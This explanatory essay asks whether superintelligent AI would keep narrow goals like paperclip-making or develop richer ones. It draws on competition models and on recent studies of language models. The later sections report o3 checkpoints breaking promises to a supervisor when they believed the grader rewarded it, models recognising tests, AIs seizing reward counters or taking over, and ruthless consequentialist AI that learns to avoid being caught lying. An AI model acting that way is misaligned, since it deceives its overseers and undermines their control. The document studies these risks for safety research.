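A harder case is an AI that outgrows the concepts used to state its goal. Suppose its goal is to keep every person alive, and it then lives among minds that can copy themselves, merge and exchange memories. It would have to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies kills anyone, and whether one of two minds dies when they merge. Protecting its old goal can't settle these questions, because the goal has no definite meaning in the new circumstances. Goertzel expects an intelligent system's concepts, including its concept of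 itself, to change in this way, sometimes quite suddenly. The AI might then end up with very different aims without ever deciding to give up the old ones.

Developers could also train an AI to reflect on its values. Bostrom allows that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. The argument for goal preservation then supports open-mindedness, because the AI would resist anything that stopped it from improving its values. This is the clearest way for a superintelligence to be open-minded about its ends. Häggström described such a machine to Lindenfors, one that makes paperclips only until it finds something worthier. Whether people would like the result depends on how the machine measures worth, which the developers would have to get right from the start.

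### Where revision could lead

Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If nearly any goal can be stable, the path can end nearly anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, every path leads to the goal that true morality prescribes. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, each attracting the paths that start near it. Developers would then want to start an AI close to a good one. The path might also never settle, in which case even a decent goal would be temporary.

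An AI that revises its goals could move away from what people value as easily as towards it. If Häggström's captor had wanted paperclips and its prisoner had wanted to preserve ecosystems, a similar ultimatum would have turned the prisoner into a second paperclip maximiser. An agent could also delete parts of a rich set of values to save storage space, since a complicated goal has more parts that it rarely uses.

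Even a perfect moral reasoner might not choose a future that people would want. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't want to advocate it. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of value. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would turn as much matter as possible, including people, into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies become hedonium. An AI that gave up paperclips for this reason would still fill almost everything within its reach with copies of one arrangement of matter.

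## Whether competition would favour replication or richer minds

An AI that would never choose to change its goals could still lose out to AIs with different ones. If many AIs copy themselves and compete for matter and energy, the kinds that spread fastest will end up with most of these resources. Some writers conclude that competition would strip minds down until they did little but replicate, while others think it would favour minds that love to learn.

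### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two lineages of AI start out equal in number. The first puts everything it has into making more of itself and grows at a continuous rate of 1.00 per period. The second spends a little on music and grows at 0.99. If *d* is the difference between the two rates and *t* is the number of periods, then

size of first ÷ size of second = e^(*d* × *t*).

After 1,000 periods the exponent is 10, so the first lineage outnumbers the second by about 22,000 to 1. The musicians have also multiplied enormously, but they hold less than one part in 20,000 of the available resources.

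Nothing could grow like this for 1,000 periods. *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. A lineage that began with one atom and grew at 1.00 per period would own them all after 161 periods. By then the first lineage would outnumber the second by only 5 to 1, and the musicians would have about a sixth of the galaxy. To reach 22,000 to 1, the first lineage would have to keep displacing the second for hundreds of periods after the galaxy was full. So a 1% handicap could leave the musicians with almost nothing or with a substantial share, depending on how long the competition lasts.

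### The case for stripped-down minds

The best-developed model of a contest like this comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists send out probes, which he calls seeds. A seed lands at a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds, most of which die on the way to their targets. The number of surviving seeds that each colony can expect to produce is

*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*),

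where *R* is the resources the colony has gathered, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose colonists at the frontier had *G* well above 1. Some of them could give up part of this surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and they would become the new frontier. Their descendants could then do the same. This continues until *G* falls to 1. Each colony then launches a great many seeds, of which on average only one founds a new colony, and the colonists have no resources left for things like music.

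Hanson doesn't expect life to be gentler behind the frontier, where most of the settled universe would lie. Stragglers who had inherited the frontier's preferences would rush to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

His colonists would still be clever. As free stars became scarce, they would put more resources into finding out which ones were taken. They would also trade a trillion ordinary seeds for a million that could get twice as far. Their means would be rich, but competition at the frontier would select for colonists who valued whatever kept them there.

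Hanson states several assumptions that the result depends on. Colonists' values must vary or mutate, and colonies must be free to act on their own values. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land gets it. The process must run long enough for selection to dominate. He admits that he hasn't modelled agreements among colonies, or slower waves of settlers with different tastes who might live on what the first wave left behind. Ten years later, Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

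Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition might eliminate consciousness or play among minds that run as software. Such minds could buy any mental skill from specialists, as companies hire outside accountants. Those that did so whenever it was cheaper would outcompete those that did all their own thinking. The result might be a productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but never play, because play no longer gives them a competitive advantage. The first version assumes that consciousness isn't the most efficient way to do any necessary job, and the second assumes the same of play. Bostrom presents both as possibilities to guard against and doesn't claim to know that they will happen.

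Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls the general pattern a multipolar trap. Competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, and whoever refuses falls behind. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, the edge disappears. In one of his examples, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes their customers sick. If the customers don't know and the government hasn't caught up, a grower who won't use it may go out of business. Spare resources and physical limits hold such traps in check for now, but Alexander doubts that they always will.

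Two replies to Alexander question how general the pattern is. *Moloch* distinguishes contests that reward the highest score on one trait from contests that require a minimum on several. If a politician can win on looks alone, substance will disappear from campaigns, but it will survive if some voters insist on it. An AI that needed partners who cared about honesty couldn't trade all its honesty for speed. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that things look much better if they are only 95% selfish. This helps if they use the other 5% to make and enforce agreements, but if they only spend it on being kind, they are in the same position as the lineage that spent 1% on music.

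Selection can make replicators simpler. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, RNA, in a test tube with everything it needed to be copied. Shorter strands copied faster, and within a few dozen rounds most of the original sequence had gone. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that people will lose human traits in a similar way as technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* applies the idea to a paperclip maximiser. It argues that a rival that spent no effort on paperclips would get better at surviving and eventually replace the maximiser, so any goal given to an AI would be unstable.

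But the test tube is a poor model of a world with intelligent competitors. Spiegelman's RNA could shed its genes because the experimenter supplied everything it had needed them for. An AI that has to find its own energy and fend off rivals can't become that simple. It might still lose its taste for music, but then it would lose any desire to make paperclips too. So if selection does strip minds down, the result would differ from the paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a narrow goal, although people might find it just as empty.

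### Expanding first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the far future, argues that a civilisation with rich values need not expand much more slowly than one that values only expansion. He imagines two civilisations that begin to spread at the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading happy and interesting lives. The Eudaimonians can expand nearly as fast as the Locusts if they wait until there is nothing left to claim before building the societies they want.

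To wait, the Eudaimonians must use some of the room on their probes to carry instructions for later. Shulman estimates that these instructions might add one part in a billion to the data on a probe that already carries star maps and a vast technical library. Since data is only part of the load, the probe might slow down by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. In the growth example, the same difference of one part in a trillion would leave the two lineages equal to nine decimal places when the galaxy filled up.

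The Eudaimonians would even copy the Locusts' wasteful methods, such as dismantling whole solar systems to gain a little speed, as long as this won them more stars than it used up. They would stop when the frontier closed, which would happen eventually because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If the two civilisations then split the reachable universe evenly, Shulman says, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had taken it all.

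Selection might also act over fewer generations than Hanson supposed. *Space races* points out that his settlers make short hops, which gives evolution many rounds to act, while a model of long-range settlement has only a few. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then make copies for every star in its galaxy, and a 1% handicap would make little difference over two or three rounds of copying.

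Hanson broadly accepted the point when Shulman made it. He said patient settlers could keep a large share if they controlled a large part of the early frontier and competed as hard as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

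Patience would fail if there were endless new stars in every direction, because even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, a lag of one part in a trillion amounts to a trillion light years, and the Locusts would have surrounded the Eudaimonians long before then.

Patience also fails if settlers can't defend what they hold. Suppose two neighbours have 100 units of resources each, and one spends all 100 on attack. If 10 units of defence are enough to stop the attack, the other neighbour has 90 left for a good life. If defence takes as much as attack, that neighbour has nothing left, and the contest goes on after the frontier has closed. Shulman thinks interstellar distances give some protection. Settlers who expected to be overrun could also use their resources quickly instead of making them last for trillions of years, though they would get less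 out of what they had.

The instructions also have to survive the journey. A probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors, so it should mutate far less than an animal lineage does. Error correction wouldn't stop a mind from deliberately revising its goals, though. Somebody also has to launch patient probes with good instructions, and one of Shulman's readers doubted that anyone would pay for this when a plain replicator was easier to build.

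Shulman's argument applies equally to a paperclip maximiser, which could also expand first and make its paperclips later. If he is right, competition would weed out agents that wanted their music or paperclips immediately, but it would do little to favour either goal among agents that could wait. The future would then depend mainly on the goals the competitors started with.

### The case for minds that value intelligence

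The British philosopher Nick Land accepts that competition is merciless but expects it to produce something grander than a bare replicator. He thinks that instrumental goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources are the only final goals that matter in the long run, and that the drive to become more intelligent is the greatest of them. He argues that an AI devoted to improving its own mind would outcompete one that served some outside purpose, so outside purposes would disappear. He doesn't expect humans to survive this and doesn't seem to object.

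The magazine profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes how Land has since gained admirers in the technology industry. Effective accelerationists, a loose movement of people who want technology to advance as fast as possible, share his trust in competition. The investor Marc Andreessen writes of a "techno-capital upward spiral" and is much more optimistic than Land about its effects on people.

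Land also adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means distrusting thought itself. But a reader of Land's essays pointed out that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or think harder about which changes to his values he would welcome.

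*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more careful version of Land's case. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence may not care about people, and disputes only that a goal like making paperclips would survive competition. The post describes such a maximiser as an odd combination of "Godlike means, buglike ends". As its understanding of physics deepened, it would have to keep translating between what it now knew about matter and the old human concept of a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while defending its territory against rivals with no such burden.

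The effect depends on the size of the burden, which the post doesn't estimate. The burden is the same kind of quantity as the Eudaimonians' extra data. If translation reduces the AI's growth by one part in a million each period, a rival without that burden needs ten million periods to become 22,000 times as large. An AI could also write down a precise definition of a paperclip once and not consult it again until it had finished expanding.

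A mind that loves intelligence and wants to understand everything will sometimes work on theorems that help it neither to spread nor to defend itself, so a rival that studies only what it needs will grow a little faster. Competition therefore favours having intelligence and using it well, but the argument for stripped-down minds counts against loving intelligence for its own sake, just as it counts against loving music. The post acknowledges that an AI could pursue science merely as a means, but argues that an agent's motives must also survive reflection and unforeseen situations, and that a mind that values intelligence directly would do better at this. That may be true, but nobody has tested it on AIs anything like the ones in question.

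The post uses humans as its evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider. The post argues that goals grow with intelligence, so a superintelligence is unlikely to keep one as rigid as a bacterium's pursuit of sugar. This is a fair reason to doubt that a crude drive would stay crude, but it is weaker evidence about competition, because physicists did not outcompete other people by having more children.

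Among other objections on the forum, one reader pointed out that an AI needn't drop a goal just because it arose by accident in training. Another asked what "more intelligence" would mean, given that there are endless kinds of mathematics and endless ways to be a mind. A love of intelligence wouldn't by itself determine which kinds to pursue, so it would leave most of the future undecided.

A third reader mentioned ants, which have done extremely well without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and pick up useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The post's author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a good answer where the cleverer side can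 change the conditions of the competition, but it is less convincing for bacteria, which have kept pace with decades of new antibiotics.

### Whether rivals keep learning worthwhile

One of Yudkowsky's commenters makes a different case for richer minds, based on which animals get bored. Parrots, dogs and humans suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish don't seem to. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and few offspring. They also tend to live in varied or changing surroundings, so they have to learn as individuals. Alligators are an exception, because they are large and long-lived but seem content to lie still.

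The commenter infers that competition between intelligent minds would keep their surroundings changing, so learning would stay useful and boredom would persist. He thinks minds that evolve in competition would be far more likely to have values we could live with than minds that engineers build from a fixed list of human values. He therefore wants to study the conditions that gave rise to curiosity and affection, and then ensure that they continue to hold.

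Constant change would keep even the cheesecake eater exploring, but wouldn't make it enjoy exploring. The comparison between animals also covers only one planet, where all the animals are related and none could calculate what a piece of knowledge was worth.

The commenter's further claim, that intelligence never disappears from a lineage once it has evolved, isn't a safe rule. Myxozoans, tiny parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nervous systems because a host does much of what nerves once did for them. Software that could rent its thinking from others might similarly lose its own ability to think, as in Bostrom's scenario.

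### Wanting to replicate and being selected to

"Replication" can mean a goal or an outcome. An agent whose final goal is replication wants as many copies of itself as possible and would give up anything else to get them. Replication is an outcome when a population is made up of whatever left the most copies, and the members of that population may have many different goals.

Pressman uses falling human birth rates to show that selection for replication need not produce a desire to replicate. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and that selection was stronger than any an engineer is likely to apply to an AI. Yet people in rich countries now have fewer children than their ancestors did, because the desires that once led to children often no longer do. AIs descended from good replicators might likewise have goals that only happened to help their ancestors spread.

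In a reply also quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect, which have grown much faster than the people around them. Unless some central power prevents it, he says, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and push incomes back towards subsistence. He adds that incomes can't keep growing faster than population for ever, since doubling every century for a million years would multiply them by about 10³⁰⁰⁰.

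The arithmetic supports his view if the difference in growth lasts. A group that makes up one person in a thousand and grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else will be half the population in about 345 years. But it also has to keep its children in the group, and its habits could change over that time.

But the Hutterites don't support the bleakest picture, in which pure replicators win. They have large families as part of a way of life that includes worship, singing and shared meals, not because they want to maximise the number of Hutterites. Their beliefs spread partly because they lead people to have more children, so selection can favour those beliefs without turning anyone into a pure replicator.

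With enough time and variation, selection should still favour agents that want descendants directly, because they will keep pursuing that goal when circumstances change. Hanson's colonists are like this, since they plan ahead and the planners who care most about staying on the frontier do best there. AIs that can redesign themselves might come to want descendants directly much sooner than animals would, but nobody knows whether this would happen before the frontier closed.

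### If one AI ends the competition

All these arguments assume that a superintelligence has rivals. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any challenge to its control. If one superintelligence gained such control, it could ban faster replicators or shut them down. It could also devote as many resources as it liked to music or paperclips, because no competitor would be there to take advantage.

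*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says the most serious objection to its case is that an agent with a stupid goal would only have to win once, rather than survive competition for ever. The post replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee, all of which takes intelligence. In the discussion, the post's author compared such a winner to Rome and the British Empire, which controlled large domains and then stagnated and broke up.

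The comparison seems weak, because Rome and Britain had foreign rivals, and their rulers died and left power to people with different aims. A superintelligence could staff its whole government with copies of itself and check them against one another. It would need to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maximiser could do that just to make more paperclips. Its control might still fail if its copies' goals diverged over billions of years, or if it met an alien civilisation that had also been expanding. Competition would then resume, and the superintelligence could follow Shulman's strategy of expanding first.

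A singleton could also be the best protection for rich values, though it would protect an empty goal just as well. Alexander hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a power that optimises for human values and keeps competition from destroying them. Bostrom's 2004 paper likewise suggests that only some form of global coordination could reliably steer evolution away from the outcomes he fears.

The length of the contest would also matter. If one AI won within a few years, a 1% difference in growth would have almost no time to compound. Neither Hanson's frontier nor Land's drive towards intelligence would shape the winner much, so it would keep whatever goals its training had given it.

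## What today's AI systems show about the goals of later ones

Nobody has trained a superintelligence, so the evidence about what goals training would give one comes from weaker systems, mostly language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers, which teaches it to write as a helpful assistant, a character that researchers call a persona. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning on many tasks, where the reward is a score from a grader, often just a program that checks whether an answer is right.

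Researchers can ask a finished model what it values, make it choose between outcomes, leave it without a task, or measure how much its output varies. They can also study which tendencies its training rewards. Self-reports are the weakest evidence, because a model trained to write like a helpful assistant will report a helpful assistant's values whether or not it holds them. Behaviour without a task comes closest to a test of final goals, since it may show what an agent does when nothing useful is required. Studies of training reveal less about any one model's goals, but they are a better guide to future systems if developers keep using similar methods.

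### Shared concepts

Yudkowsky once suggested that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. Pressman thinks deep learning has made this much less plausible, because separately trained networks seem to learn to represent the world in similar ways.

One way to compare two networks is to show both the same pictures and check whether they represent the same ones as most alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models this way and found that the more capable ones resembled each other more. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

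Pressman adds that researchers can now translate between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples. He also cites work on images altered slightly to fool a network. The alterations used to look like meaningless noise, which suggested that networks represented the world in an alien way. When a network is trained with better methods, an alteration that makes it misread a handwritten digit tends to make the digit look like the wrong one to humans too.

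An AI that groups things roughly as people do would not count a thousand shades of one game level as variety, but it might not mind playing that level forever. Pressman concedes this. Networks trained on the same universe may represent it in similar ways and still differ in the part that selects actions, which leaves a vast range of possible goals, including the paperclip maximiser's. A company could attach a foolish goal to a powerful predictor and planner, even though a machine with such a goal could never have built itself.

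Shared concepts could still make some goals easier to acquire. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has concepts of kindness, discovery and a grader before reinforcement learning starts, and training might form a goal around one of them.

### What models say, choose and do with free time

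For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used Claude to search about 700,000 of its own conversations for the values it expressed. They found 3,307 values, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. These are the virtues of a good employee, and Anthropic trains Claude to have them. The list shows that Claude can talk about many values, but it could express all of them without wanting a varied world.

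Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested choices instead. For *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, they repeatedly showed models two outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers:

chance of choosing A over B = Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average utilities of A and B, *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much those utilities vary between trials, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time.

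The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

A model can acquire fairly stable preferences that nobody intended, which supports those who distrust training. The consistency of those preferences favours neither view, because a paperclip maximiser's choices would also be perfectly consistent. Forcing a model to choose between options can also produce a ranking of things it would never pursue unprompted.

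Models behave more oddly when they have nothing to do. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given hardly any instructions. Nearly all turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. Many then drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence.

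The copies were free to discuss anything, and nearly every pair took up the same philosophy and then ran out of things to say. Someone who holds the rich-goals view could cite the choice of philosophy as support. But two copies of one model share the same tendencies and can amplify them, so this pattern may be another form of the repetition that Pressman expects developers to counter with boredom-like machinery.

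Stefan Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, another paper from 2025, gave six models a memory and a continuous cycle of thinking and acting, but no task. Over 18 runs, some agents carried out projects, some investigated their own thinking, and others theorised about what they were. Some models did the same kind of thing on every run. All of this would look like curiosity in a person. But 18 runs is a small sample, and a model trained entirely on completing tasks may respond to an invitation to do anything as if it were another task.

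Pressman, by contrast, expects exploration because successful agent designs keep including it. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that used a language model to play the building game *Minecraft* and set itself steadily harder challenges. Voyager explored widely, but its developers had instructed it to discover as many different things as it could. The example supports his prediction that useful agents will seek out things to learn, but it doesn't show whether any of them would do so unprompted.

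### Sameness in what models write

The clearest evidence of monotony comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for which Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied the answers of more than 70 models. They found that a model often repeats itself when asked the same thing again, and that models from different companies give very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, most were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest called time a weaver.

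An AI that repeats itself as these models do might fill a galaxy with versions of the same idea. But the models couldn't remember their earlier attempts, and a person with no memory of yesterday might tell the same joke every morning even if repetition bored them. A fairer test would show one model everything it had already written and measure whether it moved on to something new without being asked.

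Reinforcement learning may reduce variety further. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies a failure it calls strategy collapse, in which a model ends up with too few ways of solving a problem. Its derivation gives the change in the probability of any one path to a solution as roughly

change in *π* = *η* × *π* × *f* + noise,

where *π* is the path's present probability, *η* is the learning rate, and *f* measures how much training favours the path. Because *π* appears on the right-hand side, a path that is already common gains more than an equally good one that is rare. Biologists use an equation of the same form for competing species.

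Developers have a practical reason to prevent this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained by reinforcement, gives the rate at which the score *R* improves as

d*R*/d*t* = *κη* × *σ*,

where *κη* is a constant for the training recipe and *σ* is how widely the scores vary among the model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt scores the same, the model has nothing to learn from. After fitting the constant on a single run, the Beam researchers predicted the gains across 318 runs, and their predictions correlated with the real gains at 0.79. So developers who want a model to keep improving will want it to keep trying different things. That gives them a use for varied attempts, much as the cheesecake eater has a use for new recipes until it finds a good enough one.

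### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that only tries to get a high score from its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The same problem arises in simpler systems. Researchers once rewarded a game-playing AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

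*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two motives. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. They wrote one set of fake documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another in which the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing at any cost. They trained one copy of each version on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

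The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would score well. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

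A second experiment used choices of programming style, such as whether to write double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's choices changed much less from version to version. This counts against the explanation that reinforcement learning had simply made the model more willing to act on anything it read.

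These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or too narrow a range of it, to show the effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

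Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on its tests. Believing that the grader wanted something shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

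A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% on each training step where it earns reward, and a run has 1,000 steps. A trick that works in only one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which works everywhere. If the whole run takes place in that environment, both grow about 21,000-fold and the trick keeps its lead. If the run is split evenly among ten environments, each with its own such trick, every trick earns reward on only 100 steps and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking still grows 21,000-fold and finishes with nearly eight times the weight of any one trick.

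*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

But reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works in every training environment. Doing what the developers meant also works, as long as the grader is accurate, and a general love of solving problems might too. If these strategies earn equal scores, training doesn't favor any of them, and the outcome depends largely on which was more likely to begin with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* bases its predictions mainly on these starting probabilities and the rewards.

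Grader mistakes break the tie in favor of reward-seeking. If the grader disagrees with the developers on one step in a hundred, reward-seeking earns more reward on ten steps out of 1,000 and gains a factor of only 1.1 over doing what the developers meant. Over 100,000 steps, it gains a factor of about 21,000. As in competition among AI lineages, a small advantage can become large if it compounds for long enough. Better graders would help, and so would starting with a model that strongly tended to do what its developers meant.

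### What a reward-seeker would do with a galaxy

If reward is an AI's final goal, its ideal future could be as empty as the paperclip maximiser's. Pressman argues that any very capable planner that wants its reward to be high for as long as possible will find it easier to seize the counter that records the reward than to do the work. It would then use its abilities to protect the counter. It might do a great deal of science along the way, but only to keep the recorded reward high.

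Many reward-seekers would want less than this. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a broader class of AIs, those that pursue whatever gets their behaviour selected. It notes that a reward-seeker may care only about the score for what it is doing now. Copies of such an AI would have no common goal, and developers could satisfy many of them with few resources. Redwood still expects wildly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk of humans losing control. If such an AI took over, it might leave most of the galaxy alone once its score was secure.

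The o3 experiment doesn't show which of these futures to expect, because it doesn't distinguish reward as a final goal from reward as a means. A model might please its grader to avoid having its real goals retrained, and those goals could be almost anything, including a love of discovery. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to tell which is happening by reading a model's written reasoning. When reward was mentioned, the model would speculate at length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

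Pressman doesn't expect the first general agents to seize their reward counters. He compares the temptation to heroin, which most people avoid because they have learned to fear what it would do to the rest of their lives. An agent trained on long projects might similarly learn that cheating on one step ruins the whole project. In his experiments, a model began with a slight habit of repeating "yes" and ended up giving that answer to everything because an automatic judge rewarded it. Developers can sometimes remove such a habit before it becomes a strategy. He grants that this only delays the problem. Preventing cheating would also make an agent better at finishing its projects, but it wouldn't determine which projects the agent cared about.

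### Byrnes's case for ruthless machines

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless, but thinks they are a poor guide to what comes next. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He starts by observing that an AI choosing actions at random would never found a successful company or a new science. If an AI does succeed at such things, something has to explain how it finds the rare actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are realistic.

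An AI can produce skilled behavior through imitation or through consequentialism, here meaning that the AI has a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. A model trained to predict what skilled people would do can do the same thing itself, and it will be about as ruthless as the people it copies. Reinforcement learners and planning programs are consequentialist, and engineers have found for decades that such systems exploit any loophole in their instructions. If the objective is to make a person happy, the system may find that drugging the person by force achieves it. If the system is given a rule against lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

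Byrnes thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. So either another kind of AI will become superintelligent and language models never will, or developers will change language models until they rely fully on consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it. Evolution prevented it in humans by giving them social instincts, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a machine.

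Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks what it would take for them to invent new sciences, as humans did with no outside help. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by whether they get results. Over the centuries, the influence of the human text they were trained on would fade.

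One commenter replied that humans in the box would also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless, and a model that imitated people well enough might copy both traits. The commenter also asked whether even people who forgot everything after an hour could make discoveries by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a man before and after he spends a month learning a branch of mathematics, but not the learning that changed him. He attributes nearly all of their abilities to imitation, but another objection in the discussion was that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. If reinforcement learning already supplies much of their ability, they are a fairer test of his theory than he thinks, and their mostly decent behaviour is some evidence against it. The late version of o3, however, supports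 his theory.

Even if Byrnes is right about ruthlessness, a lack of sympathy doesn't determine the machine's goals. He says a ruthless AI could in principle create a wonderful future, though he thinks trying to build one would be extremely dangerous. His argument about strong search is more worrying for the rich-goals view. A strong search for ways to satisfy a loosely worded aim can find empty ones, and simple definitions of curiosity are easy to satisfy that way.

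### Whether a persona is a final goal

The strongest evidence for recognisable values in today's models comes from their personas, but a persona is a way of behaving in familiar situations. A final goal would also govern what a model did with powers it had never had. An assistant sacrifices nothing when it expresses delight at a question about beetles. A model that accepted a lower score to learn something useless would be better evidence of curiosity, but none of the experiments described here offers that trade.

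A persona may still shape the goals that form later. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations as internal features that a model uses to produce a character and that influence its choice of words. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the motivations that are active during training. Suppose two copies of a model write the same correct program, one out of care for the user and the other to satisfy the grader. Both earn the same reward, but training may strengthen a different motive in each. A developer who wanted a curious successor could therefore try to make curiosity active from the start of training, so that rewards reinforce it.

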